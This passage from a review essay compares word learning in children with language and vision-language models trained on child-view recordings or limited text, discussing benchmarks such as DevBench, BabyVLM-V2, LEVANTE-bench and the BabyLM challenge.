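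Nobody seems to have run both sets of models on both tests. Doing so should be fairly easy because Frank and colleagues have released their child-view encoders to researchers with access to the recordings, and Lin and colleagues have published their test.

### DevBench

The older vocabulary test is part of *DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of seven tasks, each with answers from children, adults or both.

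Two of the tasks measure object naming. In one, toddlers aged 18 to 30 months saw two pictures and heard something like "Look at the dog!" while researchers measured where they looked. The other is the four-picture vocabulary test, which people take from age three to adulthood. Two more tasks measure grammar. One involves choosing the picture that matches a sentence such as "The brown horse chases the white dog", and a wrong picture may show a brown dog chasing a white horse. The other uses pairs of captions with the same words in a different order. The last three tasks compare how models and people judge the similarity of words or pictures.

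Tan and colleagues care less about whether a model is right than about whether it answers as people do. For trial *t*, let *h<sub>t</sub>* be the share of people who chose each picture and *m<sub>t</sub>* the model's matching scores. The distance between them over *T* trials is

$$D^{*} = \min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h_t \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(\beta m_t)\big)$$

The softmax turns the model's scores into probabilities, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*<sub>KL</sub> is zero when these equal the human shares. The number β raises or lowers the model's confidence in all its answers, and the formula uses the value that brings the probabilities closest to the human shares.

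On the vocabulary test, the distance was 0.179 for a large version of CLIP and 0.740 for CVCL, the same as for an untrained network. Weaker models answered more like young children, and stronger ones more like older children and adults. But the measure can be misleading. SigLIP, a web-trained model, chose the right picture 92.4% of the time and still had a distance of 0.612. Tan and colleagues excluded it from their later analyses as an outlier.

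CVCL was the most human-like of the trained models on one task, which compares how models and infants group pictures. Its similarity to the infants was 0.138, and no other trained model exceeded 0.031. Tan and colleagues suggest that CVCL represents pictures more like an infant does. However, an untrained network scored 0.246, nearly as high as the 0.251 similarity between one half of the infants and the other. Because the untrained network scored higher than every trained model, the task is poor evidence that CVCL learned to see as infants do.

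The benchmark is also small. Lin and colleagues point out that the toddler task has 75 trials covering only 28 words. CVCL scored 27.7% on the vocabulary test when they ran it, and 32.8% when Tan and colleagues did. After correction, those scores correspond to knowing 4% and 10% of the words.

### Ten tasks from a test for toddlers

The NIH Baby Toolbox is a standardised assessment for children aged 1 to 42 months, released in February 2025. *BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned the Toolbox's vision-related measures into ten tasks for models. It replaced most of the cartoon drawings with pictures from SAYCam, so that a model trained on SAYCam would see familiar scenes. The tasks cover vocabulary, locating a named object, matching details and orientation, memory, following an object that moves out of view, and several kinds of counting and comparing.

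Their model joins a vision encoder to a language model with 1.1 billion weights. Both were trained from scratch on SAYCam, and the whole system was then fine-tuned on about 150,000 questions and answers for eight of the tasks. It averaged 55.2%, compared with 31.8% for random guessing. GPT-4o averaged 74.6% and GPT-5 averaged 87.6%, while three small open models averaged between 33.2% and 47.0%.

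That average is a poor measure of word learning because only two of its 11 scores, picture vocabulary and locating a named object, depend on knowing what words refer to.

| Task | Guessing | SAYCam model | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which picture has more dots or shapes** | 50.0% | 98.4% | 97% |
| **Matching details** | 33.3% | 91.3% | 87% |
| **Memory** | 25.0% | 75.3% | 67% |
| **Counting objects** | 8.3% | 44.6% | 40% |
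| **Locating a named object** | 25.0% | 38.8% | 18% |
| **Picture vocabulary** | 25.0% | 27.4% | 3% |

The vocabulary score is low even though the pictures come from SAYCam and the model was trained on 63,900 vocabulary questions. When Wang and colleagues replaced the transcripts with captions that GPT-4o generated for the videos, the score rose only to 30.7%, so speech that poorly matched the videos wasn't this model's only problem.

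Practice explains some of the high scores. The model did no better than chance on the two tasks it hadn't practised, one of which is a two-picture version of the vocabulary test. The small open models in the comparison had no such practice, and two larger open models improved considerably when Wang and colleagues gave them practice questions. Adults have been scored on these tasks but children have not yet, and Wang and colleagues expect a survey of children to take a couple of years.

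### LEVANTE-bench

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compares models with older children. It uses 309,108 answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The six tasks cover vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, reasoning about other people's beliefs and feelings, completing a pattern of shapes, and mental rotation (recognising a shape that has been turned).

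The test adapts to each child, so a six-year-old and a twelve-year-old might both get 70% right on very different questions. To compare them, the researchers estimate an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question. In the simplest version, the probability of a right answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{e^{\theta-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta-\delta}}$$

An allowance for guessing is added to this. The estimates then predict how each child would have done on the whole test.

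Tan and colleagues compared children with 22 models, all trained on large collections of data, at three levels: which tasks were hard, which questions within a task were hard, and which wrong answers were common. Larger models matched children more closely on which tasks were hard. The match on individual questions was weak. For example, children did relatively well at addition and badly at fractions, while models had the most trouble counting things in pictures. The models did well on vocabulary and sentences, but all of them, including GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored close to chance on mental rotation.

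The wording of the instructions can also change a verdict. Depending on the prompt, one small model scored from 48.2% to 84.1% on vocabulary, or from 31% to 79% after correction for guessing. Contrastive models avoid this problem because they don't need instructions.

Tan and colleagues had no access to a generative model trained on children's recordings. Frank and colleagues' best contrastive model scored 48% on the vocabulary task, or 31% after correction, compared with a score of 75.5% on the 60 common objects.

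### How the choice of test changes the gap

The table shows corrected results for pairs of models on eight tests. The size of the gap between web-trained and child-trained models depends heavily on the test.

| Test | What it measures | Pictures | Web-trained model | Child-trained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Labeled-S** | Naming | Sam's footage | CLIP, 56% | CVCL, 49% | 7 |
| **Konkle objects (64)** | Naming | Product-style photographs | CLIP, 99% | CVCL, 13% | 86 |
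| **DevBench, toddler words** | Naming | Pictures made for infants | CLIP, 97% | CVCL, 18% | 79 |
| **DevBench, vocabulary** | Naming | Photographs | CLIP, 95% | CVCL, 10% | 85 |
| **DevBench, sentences** | Grammar | Cartoons | CLIP, 16% | CVCL, −3% | 19 |
| **Machine-DevBench, nouns** | Naming | Generated | CLIP, 89% | BabyView CLIP+, 4% | 85 |
| **Machine-DevBench, sentences** | Grammar | Generated | CLIP, 41% | BabyView CLIP+, 8% | 33 |
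| **BabyVLM-V2, vocabulary** | Naming | Crops from SAYCam | GPT-5, 93% | SAYCam model, 3% | 90 |

The gap can look small on a test when web-trained models also do badly on it. On DevBench's sentences, for example, CLIP is only 19 points ahead of CVCL. TinyLLaVA, a web-trained model that includes a language model, scored 78.2% on the same sentences, or 71% after correction, which puts it 73 points ahead of CVCL. CVCL ignores word order, so more footage wouldn't help it with most of these sentences. The gap is also small on Labeled-S, but there the overlapping categories probably lower every model's score.

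Internet-style photographs can widen the gap between child-trained and web-trained models because they resemble the web-trained models' training data. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt their tasks with unfamiliar frames from Ego4D, their child-trained model's average score fell from 55.2% to 41.1%, or from 34% to 14% after correction. Cartoons may put web-trained models at a similar disadvantage, although children can generalise from drawings by the age of two.

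But the style of the pictures can't explain most of the gap in naming. On crops from SAYCam, GPT-5 still scores 90 points higher than a model that learned from SAYCam. Those crops may favour web-trained models somewhat, because GPT-4o labelled the frames and another web-trained model cut out the objects. Off-the-shelf encoders also kept a clear lead when Frank and colleagues tested them on BabyView frames.

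The choice of test words can change which model scores higher. Lin and colleagues tested their models on a shared set of words, but their software can also build a new Machine-DevBench from any single training corpus. If each team built a test from its own corpus, their models would be tested on different words. A model that knew 40% of a 500-word vocabulary would then score higher than one that knew 20% of a 5,000-word vocabulary, even though the second knew five times as many words.

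Using a fixed list of words avoids this, but the model then loses points for words missing from the recordings. A comparison of algorithms should leave those words out, because no algorithm can learn what "swordfish" refers to from recordings in which nobody says it. A test of whether the recordings contain enough to teach a child's vocabulary should include them, because their absence is part of the answer.

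## How children's learning differs from the models'

Children's vocabularies grow slowly at first and then quickly, whereas the models that Frank and colleagues tested on 60 common objects improved gradually. This difference could be a clue about the learning algorithm. If children learn more from each hour of speech as they get older and models don't, more hours alone won't make a model learn as a child does.

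### How many words a child hears

Michael Frank, who led that BabyView study, had earlier compared children's experience with the training data of language models in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). He estimated that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Children who hear the least get about a tenth of that. Even a 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week has probably encountered no more than about 400 million words. GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens, and another model, Chinchilla, on about a trillion.

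In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), Frank gives 30 to 40 million as an approximate upper bound on the number of words a child has heard by age three, and notes that even open-source models now routinely train on trillions. One trillion words is at least 25,000 times that bound.

Comparing word counts exaggerates how inefficient the models are, because a model trained on trillions of words learns chemistry and computer programming in addition to everyday speech. Frank (2023) points out that researchers also tend to give models hard reasoning problems and children simple tasks with plenty of help. Children get much of their information from sight and touch, which word counts leave out. It would be fairer to train a model on about as many words as a child hears and track how it improves during training.

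### A model of accelerating word learning

Frank made that comparison in August 2026. The data on children came from vocabulary checklists, on which parents ticked the words their child said. Parents completed at least three checklists for each of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. Three sets of records came from American children, one from Norway and one from Japan.

Many psychologists describe word learning as filling buckets. Each word has its own bucket, every time a child hears the word a drop falls in, and the child learns the word when its bucket is full. Frank's model allows the drops to get bigger as the child grows. As in LEVANTE-bench, the probability *P* that child *i* says word *j* depends on the child's ability θ<sub>*i*</sub> minus the word's difficulty δ<sub>*j*</sub>, but here ability depends on age *t* in months:

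$$\theta_i(t) = \xi_i + \kappa_i \log\frac{t}{18} + \log H$$

Here ξ<sub>*i*</sub> is how efficiently the child learns at 18 months and *H* is the number of waking hours in a month, about 365. The exponent κ<sub>*i*</sub> (kappa) measures acceleration. Its role is easier to see after rewriting the formula in terms of odds, the chance that the child says the word divided by the chance that the child doesn't:

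$$\frac{P}{1-P} = H\,e^{\xi_i-\delta_j}\left(\frac{t}{18}\right)^{\kappa_i}$$

If κ is 1, the odds grow in proportion to age, so every month of experience adds the same amount to them. If κ is larger, later months add more. The table shows how a child's chance of saying "spoon" would grow if it were 10% at 18 months.

| Age | κ = 1 | κ = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| **18 months** | 10% | 10% |
| **20 months** | 11% | 28% |
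| **24 months** | 13% | 78% |
| **30 months** | 16% | 98% |

The child would reach a 50% chance of saying "spoon" at 13 and a half years if κ = 1, but before 22 months if κ = 12. With κ = 12, a month of speech at age two adds about 24 times as much as a month at 18 months.

Frank's estimates of the average κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five sets of records. A version of the model with κ fixed at 1 fitted much worse, and could fit the checklists only if the ages at which children learn the words ranged from 5 months to 21 years. Frank also used five checklists from each of several hundred Norwegian children to predict the next one, and allowing for acceleration improved the prediction for 92% of the children. Children seem to differ considerably in how much they accelerate, but most had too few checklists to measure their individual acceleration.

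### The same measurement on GPT-2

Frank trained small GPT-2 models on English transcripts from the CHILDES archive. The full set has 24 million words, about what a child hears by age three. He measured each model's surprisal at 609 checklist words. Surprisal is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. It falls along an S-shaped curve as a model learns a word, and the steepness of that curve can be expressed in the same units as κ.

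The values clustered around 1, meaning that the models' learning did not accelerate. In this first test, the models made repeated passes over the same text, which isn't much like how children learn. So Frank also trained 180 models from scratch on 18 amounts of text, from half a million words to the full 24 million. These models showed no acceleration either.

The average loss tells a similar story. It followed the kind of curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to their language models, *L*(*D*) = *E* + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>. The loss above *E* is the part that more text can remove, and the share of it that the model is removing per unit of ln *D* stays the same at every size:

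$$\frac{-dL/d\ln D}{L-E} = \beta \approx 0.32$$

Each doubling of a model's training text removes about a fifth of its remaining reducible loss. Frank calculated the equivalent figure for children and found that it rose with age.

To address the possible objection that he estimated κ differently for children and models, he fitted the models' S-shaped curve to the share of children who did not yet say each word. In one of the American datasets, this gave a κ of 8.2, or 13.2 after correcting for the flattening caused by averaging many children together. Even the uncorrected figure is far higher than the models' κ.

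### Reasons to doubt the size of the difference

The two measurements aren't equivalent, even though the same curve is used for both. A parent either ticks a word or leaves it blank, while surprisal captures every small improvement. A learner that improves steadily for months can seem to change suddenly if we record only whether it has passed a threshold.

The bucket picture shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a child says a word after 50 useful examples of it, which arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and every example counts the same. The number of examples received by a given age then varies little around its average, so the child's chance of having reached 50 rises steeply with age. At the age when that chance is 50%, it rises as steeply as in Frank's formula with κ at about 11. So a high κ doesn't by itself prove that the drops get bigger. The version with κ fixed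 at 1 doesn't represent this possibility, because it fixes the steepness too.

Researchers could check how much this matters fairly easily, because Frank has released the GPT-2 models. They could count a word as known once its surprisal falls below a cutoff, then fit the resulting yes-or-no records as if they were checklists. If κ stayed near 1, the contrast with children would be much more convincing.

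Frank's stronger evidence for bigger drops is the number of times children hear a word before they say it. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. Frank combined the age at which children learn each word with how often it occurs in speech to children, and found that children had heard words learned later fewer times before learning them. The pattern is clear for nouns, where age accounts for 38% of the variation in the number of hearings, but weak for verbs (7%) and descriptive words (3%). The checklists may also create some of the pattern, because they contain words that toddlers commonly learn, and a rare word that takes thousands of hearings is unlikely to be among them.

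Age is also an imperfect measure of experience. Recordings from four earlier projects showed no significant change in words per hour as children grew, but older babies are awake for longer. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) assume that infants are awake with speech to listen to for two hours a day in the early months and eight by 14 months. If the rise is steady, a child's total listening time roughly triples between the first and second birthdays, while age doubles. A κ of 12 per unit of age would then be about 7 per unit of experience. That is still well above 1, but part of the acceleration would come from the data.

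Frank acknowledges other limits. Parents' reports are well tested but indirect, and these count only the words a child says, so κ could partly measure how fast children learn to talk. The study also fits curves to records without changing how the children learned, so it can't show what causes the acceleration.

### A model that keeps pace with children

By contrast, Raviv and colleagues at Princeton trained neural networks whose vocabulary seems to grow like a child's. They recorded video and audio in family homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over most of each child's first 1,000 days, and trained a separate model on the speech around each of eight children. Software transcribed the speech and read it aloud in clean synthetic voices. Each model starts with no text or list of words. It first learns to sort the synthetic speech into short units, then to predict which unit comes next.

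A word counted as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sounds 15 times. By that standard, the models reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of the children on average, based on the words parents said their children understood.

However, the researchers built in much of this agreement. They set the speed of training using the age when each child understood 50 words. They timed the rise in the predictor's learning rate to the age when the child knew half the list, and chose the amount of rehearsal that gave the best match. The 15-prediction rule is also the kind of threshold that makes gradual learning look sudden. And a model can complete the sound of "spoon" without linking the word to the object, so this is not yet grounded word learning.

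The experiments in which they changed one thing at a time are more informative. With all of one child's speech, about ten million words a year, the model learned nearly all of the 649 checklist words by 24 months. With 30% of each day's speech, it learned only 80. Rehearsal mattered just as much. At the end of each simulated day, the model went over speech sampled mostly from recent days. It learned poorly when it processed each day's worth of speech only one to five times, and needed 25 to 30 times to do well. That amounts to at least 250 million words of practice a year. Raviv and colleagues compare this to the replay of memories during sleep, though we can't tell from their study whether an infant's brain replays nearly that much speech.

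### Why children might speed up

If children's learning does accelerate, the simplest explanation is that the learner changes. Memory and processing speed improve greatly over the first three years. In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026) combined data from many studies and found that children keep getting better at recognising words up to age five, and that this is closely tied to their early vocabulary. A child who quickly recognises "put the" and "on the table" has more time to work out what "spoon" means. This kind of maturation is a difference in the algorithm, because the same sentence teaches an older child more. GPT-2 keeps the same architecture and training rule throughout training. Raviv and colleagues' model has something like maturation, but only because its designers programmed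 its learning rate to rise with age.

Children may also learn how to learn. A toddler who knows "cup" and hears an unfamiliar word near a cup and a whisk can infer that the word probably refers to the whisk. Knowing some grammar also helps, because the new word in "she's whisking it" must be an action. This is harder than maturation to classify as a difference in data or algorithm, because a two-year-old's method is better than a one-year-old's as a result of earlier data. The relevant difference in algorithm is therefore the ability to turn experience into better ways of learning. Language models can acquire such an ability. Frank notes that they learn to use new information within a prompt, though usually only after training on far more text than a child hears, and that training designed to teach rapid word learning might produce this ability sooner.

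Frank mentions a complication in his supplement. In 2009, Mitchell and McMurray added to the bucket model the assumption that known words make later ones easier to learn. This changed the timing and shape of vocabulary growth, but it couldn't produce acceleration unless the differences in difficulty between words already did. Learning to learn would therefore have to do more than let known words make each new one slightly easier.

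Social inference means using a speaker's gaze, gestures and apparent intentions to work out what they are talking about. It requires both data, in the form of these cues, and an algorithm that can use them. GPT-2 gets none of the cues from a transcript, and the contrastive word learners have no built-in algorithm for using them. In conversation, a child also gets responses to their own behavior, which no recording can supply to a model. When a child says "ba", for example, a parent might answer "yes, your ball!" A model trained on video of this exchange gets the parent's answer, but not as a response to anything the model did.

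Models trained only on text may still get some of the benefit of conversation. *Baby Scale* trained text models separately on the transcripts of 20 BabyView families and found large differences in the models' performance. Apart from the amount of text, the best predictors of performance included both how the words were distributed and how the conversation went back and forth.

Children's choices about what to explore are part of the algorithm too, but they also change the data. Some experiments suggest that choosing helps machines learn. Agarwal (2026), in *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers*, reports that a simulated robot learned language twice as fast when researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology gave it curiosity. Poli and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, studied how 275 infants explore, then let neural networks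 choose in a similar way which of 20 cognitive tasks to practise. The networks developed complex abilities when they also had to work within physical limits like a brain's, but the study did not involve learning language. Neither study measured how much a word learner loses by training on a recording it can't influence.

Changes in what parents say are a less likely cause of the acceleration. Frank cites evidence that parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and that ordering text by age or difficulty doesn't help language models. He leaves open whether broader changes in how parents and children interact might matter. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, describes a research team's stronger claim that children outpace AI because of how they learn, rather than how much information they receive. But one of the team, Gert Westermann,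 says in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language* that children learn by playing and talking with people. If "how they learn" includes this, it also covers differences in data.

### Guessing words from silent video

How much children need social cues depends on how ambiguous the scene is without them. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean the rabbit, part of the rabbit, or something else about the scene.

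In 1999, Jane Gillette, Lila Gleitman and colleagues tested how well adults could guess a word from the scene in which it was spoken. The adults watched silent clips of mothers playing with toddlers, with a beep when the mother said the word. Adults already have concepts that a toddler may lack, so when they fail, the scene probably doesn't contain enough information. They guessed nouns much better than verbs, even after seeing several clips for each word.

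Tamara Medina, Lila Gleitman and colleagues used a similar method in 2011 with scenes from children's homes. Most clips gave the adults little help in guessing the word, but a few made it fairly obvious. They also seemed to stick with one guess until a later scene proved it wrong, instead of keeping count of everything that had been in view. If children do the same, their algorithm is quite unlike contrastive learning, which gradually combines evidence from all the pairs.

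Critics objected to the camera position, because a camera across the room shows the whole floor covered in toys, while a toddler holding a truck may see little except the truck. In 2013, Daniel Yurovsky, Linda Smith and Chen Yu filmed the same play sessions from a tripod and from the child's head. They picked the most ambiguous naming moments and asked adults to learn made-up words by combining several clips of these moments. The adults learned from the child's view but not from the tripod's. Their success with the child's view also counts against the idea that people can't combine evidence from unclear scenes. According to *The bridge of iconicity* (2014), Yu and Smith argue more generally that toddlers reduce the ambiguity themselves by using their hands, eyes and bodies to isolate one object.

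In 2021, Yu, Smith and colleagues used head-mounted eye trackers to see where infants looked when a parent named a toy. According to *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, infants picked out one of the many objects in view instead of looking around at them, and it was about as likely to be the wrong toy as the right one. The infant's problem is therefore to find out which of its confident links between words and objects are wrong, more than to choose among a dozen candidates.

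These experiments are consistent with the finding that most speech in BabyView doesn't match the scene. They cover moments when a parent names something, often during play with a few toys, whereas the BabyView figures cover everything anyone says. A child could see the named object clearly at most of those moments and still hear nine unrelated sentences for each useful one.

The disagreement affects how much can be learned from the recordings. Head-camera video already has the advantage that Yurovsky and colleagues found, and their adults learned words from it without knowing where the child was looking. Even fairly ambiguous child-view clips therefore contain enough information for a learner that already recognises the objects. But those adults had decades of visual experience. If an infant depends on gaze to pick out one object before it can recognise many, the recordings lack important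 information.

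## What contests with a fixed word budget show

Text is easier than video to use for testing whether better algorithms can make up for scarce data, because researchers have run a contest on that question, the BabyLM challenge, since 2023. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words (the Strict track) or 10 million (Strict-Small), and may change almost everything else about how it learns.

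Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, explain the budget with an estimate that children hear two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, which they round up. At that rate, a child would take two to five years to hear ten million words, though at Frank's upper limit of a million words a month it would take only ten months.

Most of the text is not what a toddler hears. In the first corpus, film subtitles made up 31% of the words, ordinary and simplified Wikipedia 25%, and transcribed speech to children 5%. The share of speech to children has since risen to about 28%. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which describes an entry to the latest round, reasonably points out that the contest does not require entrants to simulate a child completely.

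The main test of grammar, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Another set of tasks, GLUE, tests skills such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and models get extra training on labelled examples of each task.

### How close the first winner came to Llama 2

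ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel at the University of Oslo, won both text tracks in 2023. It learns by filling in hidden words, as the older model BERT does. It combines several known improvements to the transformer and lets each layer use the output of every earlier layer. The table compares it with the organisers' best baseline, OPT-125M, and with Llama 2, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights.

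| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OPT-125M** | 10 million words | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| **ELC-BERT** | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| **OPT-125M** | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| **ELC-BERT** | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| **Llama 2** | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |

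ELC-BERT did better with 10 million words than the baseline did with 100 million, so its effective data multiplier over that baseline was more than 10. No model that learns words from child-view video has yet shown a comparable gain.

ELC-BERT's lead over Llama 2 is less impressive than it looks, because it comes entirely from one test, MSGS. In that test, a model gets extra training on sentences whose labels fit both a grammatical rule, such as "contains an adjective", and a superficial one, such as "contains the word 'the'". Its answers on new sentences then show which rule it learned. The score is 1 if it always follows the grammatical rule and −1 if it always follows the superficial one. MSGS counts for a fifth of the total, so ELC-BERT's advantage of 0.21 on it adds 0.042 to the overall score, more than the whole lead of 0.03.

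Llama 2 scored higher on GLUE than the contest entries, even though they trained on each task and it had only examples in a prompt. The organisers had also removed test items containing words that appear fewer than twice in the 10-million-word corpus. This is fair to the small models, but it excludes much of what a model could learn from trillions of words.

The grammar result, however, is hard to dismiss. The best entry scored within about three points of people on the grammar benchmark BLiMP, and Warstadt and colleagues think such scores reflect real grammatical generalisations.

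Other abilities have been slower to appear. When the organisers gave their baseline models tasks through prompts alone, the models scored no better than chance. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the mechanism a model needs for learning from a prompt develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same round, scores on EWoK, a two-choice test of knowledge about the world, stayed within a few points of 50%.

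### GPT-BERT

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) covers the round won by GPT-BERT, also from Charpentier and Samuel. It trains one network on two tasks. In the GPT task, the network predicts each word from the words before it, such as "cup" from "here's your". In the BERT task, some words are missing and the network fills them in from both sides, such as "your" from "here's" and "cup". Leaving out the averaging over words, the combined loss is

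$$L = -\lambda\sum_{t}\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\;-\;(1-\lambda)\sum_{t\in M}\log p(w_t \mid w_{\setminus M})$$

where *w<sub>t</sub>* is the word at position *t*, *M* is the set of hidden positions and λ is the share of training that goes to the GPT task.

A GPT model normally predicts a missing word at the position before it, while a BERT model predicts it at the word's own position. GPT-BERT moves the BERT prediction one position earlier, so the same weights can serve both tasks.

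The organisers retrained GPT-BERT as a baseline for 2025, with three values of λ and at most ten passes over the text. They also trained GPT-2 Small in the standard way. The scores below are averages over the language tasks, with GPT-BERT tested in its fill-in mode.

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 Small** | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| **GPT-BERT, λ = 0.94** | 56.7 | 62.0 |
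| **GPT-BERT, λ = 0.50** | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| **GPT-BERT, λ = 0.06** | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| **Winning entry in 2025** | 58.3 | 58.4 |

The mixture hardly matters, since changing λ from 0.06 to 0.94 moves the score by a point at most. Every version used both tasks, so these runs don't show whether combining them helps. Much of the seven- or eight-point lead over GPT-2, which the organisers call a naive baseline, may come from other differences, including ELC-BERT's underlying architecture and a peak learning rate 140 times higher than GPT-2's.

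GPT-BERT's lead is about the same with 10 million words as with 100 million. Two amounts of text are too few to show whether it can reach a higher maximum performance or just needs less data to reach the same one.

No entry in the 2025 Strict track beat GPT-BERT. The winner was a diffusion model, which also learns by restoring hidden words. In Strict-Small, the winner beat GPT-BERT by one point with a method that chooses which words to hide based on how hard they are for the model to predict. Progress on these tests seems to have slowed after a large jump in the first round.

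A separate contest for Chinese had a similar outcome. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that the top two of 18 teams used encoder-only networks like BERT, though the third-placed team used a GPT-style one.

### Gains bought with computation

In 2023, repeated passes over the same text did not count against the word budget. ELC-BERT made more than 450 passes over the 100 million words and more than 2,000 over the 10 million, while the baselines made 20. It processed about as many training samples as BERT, whose corpus was more than 30 times larger. The multiplier of more than 10 therefore reflects both a better architecture and much more training.

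In the 2024 round, entries that used more computation tended to score higher. If a model improves by using extra computation to go over the same words again, those words still contained something it had not learned, so a shortage of data was not yet holding it back. But the improvement doesn't show that anyone has found a better way of learning, because a laboratory with more processors could have got some of it from the old method.

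From 2025, the organisers limited the total number of words a model could process, repeats included, to ten times the budget. Under that rule, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and score in the two text tracks, and concluded that some methods do better for reasons other than the computation they use.

The missing correlation is weak evidence for that. When every team is limited to ten passes, entries differ less in how much computation they use, so a correlation would be harder to see even if computation mattered as much as before. Teams also reported their own figures, and some must be wrong, because the plotted values for Strict-Small go down to about 100,000 operations, too few for a network of this kind to process one word.

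The retrained baselines are better evidence. GPT-BERT scored 57.3 after training on 10 million words, and GPT-2 Small scored 55.4 after training on 100 million. Both made ten passes over their data, and the GPT-BERT network was about a quarter of the size, so its training took very roughly a fortieth of the computation. Extra training can't explain GPT-BERT's higher score, although careful tuning might explain part of it.

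In 2023, the team that won a third track, called Loose, cut the text into chunks and joined each chunk to different neighbours 40 times. In another controlled comparison, this worked better than 40 passes over the same samples.

The contests limit words but not computation, so entrants can use more computation on each word. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) uses BabyLM's tests for this reason. A recursive transformer runs the same layers several times before producing an output.

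Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) defend the limit of ten passes in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. They consider hundreds of repetitions implausible for a child, but note that by some estimates the entries use no more computation than a child's brain. By their standard, the 400 passes available to the word learner trained on Sam's recordings would be far too many. Ten is a somewhat arbitrary limit, though. Raviv and colleagues' models needed 25 to 30 rehearsals of each day's speech to keep up with children.

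### Adding pictures

The contests have not shown that pictures help a learner that is short of text. In 2023, entrants to the Loose track could add images, sound or music, but few did, and the additions did not reliably improve scores. In 2024, the organisers supplied a corpus of 50 million words of plain text and 50 million words of captions with 2.9 million images, but none of the entries beat the baselines.

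The only multimodal entry in 2025, BitMar, scored 26.7 on the vision tasks, compared with 49.3 and 49.7 for the two baselines. It also scored below them on the language tasks.

The baselines showed little benefit from the images. They scored 55.8 and 54.7 on the language tasks, about the same as the 55.4 that GPT-2 Small got from text alone. But half of their training words came from captions, which are poor preparation for tests of dialogue and complicated grammar, so the images may have made up for worse text. Training the same networks on the same captions without the images would show whether they did.

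Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas had more success in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2024). They trained models on varying numbers of image captions, with and without the images, and tested how well the models had learned word meanings. Images made word learning more efficient, but almost only when text was scarce. The benefit sometimes disappeared once a model could also learn from which words occur together.

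The benefit that Zhuang and colleagues saw from pictures is compatible with the contest results. A hundred million words is a lot of text for such experiments, and most of the contest's tests measure grammar, which pictures don't show very well. Child-view recordings are closer to the conditions where Zhuang and colleagues saw the benefit. Lin and colleagues trained their language models on only 1.12 million words from BabyView. Unlike captions, however, most speech in BabyView doesn't describe what the camera shows, and when Lin and colleagues trained models on vision and language jointly, neither improved.

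The way the models combine words and images may also be at fault. Ganescu and colleagues did beat the multimodal baselines, in a workshop paper that won an award from Charpentier and colleagues. Their models are built around a gate that sets how much to rely on the image for each word. This resembles the option of matching a word to nothing, which helped GAVAGAI on Sam's recordings. Ganescu and colleagues also argued that the image embeddings supplied by the organisers limited the entries' performance.

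### Adding a teacher

The 2025 round had a track for learning through interaction. A larger model, such as a Llama with eight billion weights, could correct or grade what the student model wrote. The student could receive at most 100 million words and write at most 100 million, and it had no access to the larger model's weights or probabilities.

In the organisers' baseline, the student model continues a passage and Llama rewrites the continuation. The student then trains on the corrected passage and learns to prefer Llama's version to its own. The winning entry has the student continue stories and uses Llama's grades for coherence, readability and creativity as rewards.

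| Model | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 Small, text only** | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| **Interaction baseline (GPT-2 Small)** | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| **Winning interaction entry** | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| **GPT-BERT, λ = 0.50, text only** | 62.7 | 24.2 |

The human-likeness score combines measures such as how well a model's difficulty with each word matches people's reading times. The models in the first two rows have the same architecture, so they are the fairest comparison. With interaction, the score was about a point lower on the language tasks and three points higher on human-likeness. The gain may not mean much, because the human-likeness score is unstable. Two versions of one Strict-Small method scored 58.3 and 58.0 on the language tasks but 8.4 and 26.7 on human-likeness.

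Conversation may still help children, since a grade for creativity is very different from a parent's reply. A large benefit from a teacher would also have been hard to interpret, because Llama's corrections draw on far more text than the student's budget allows.

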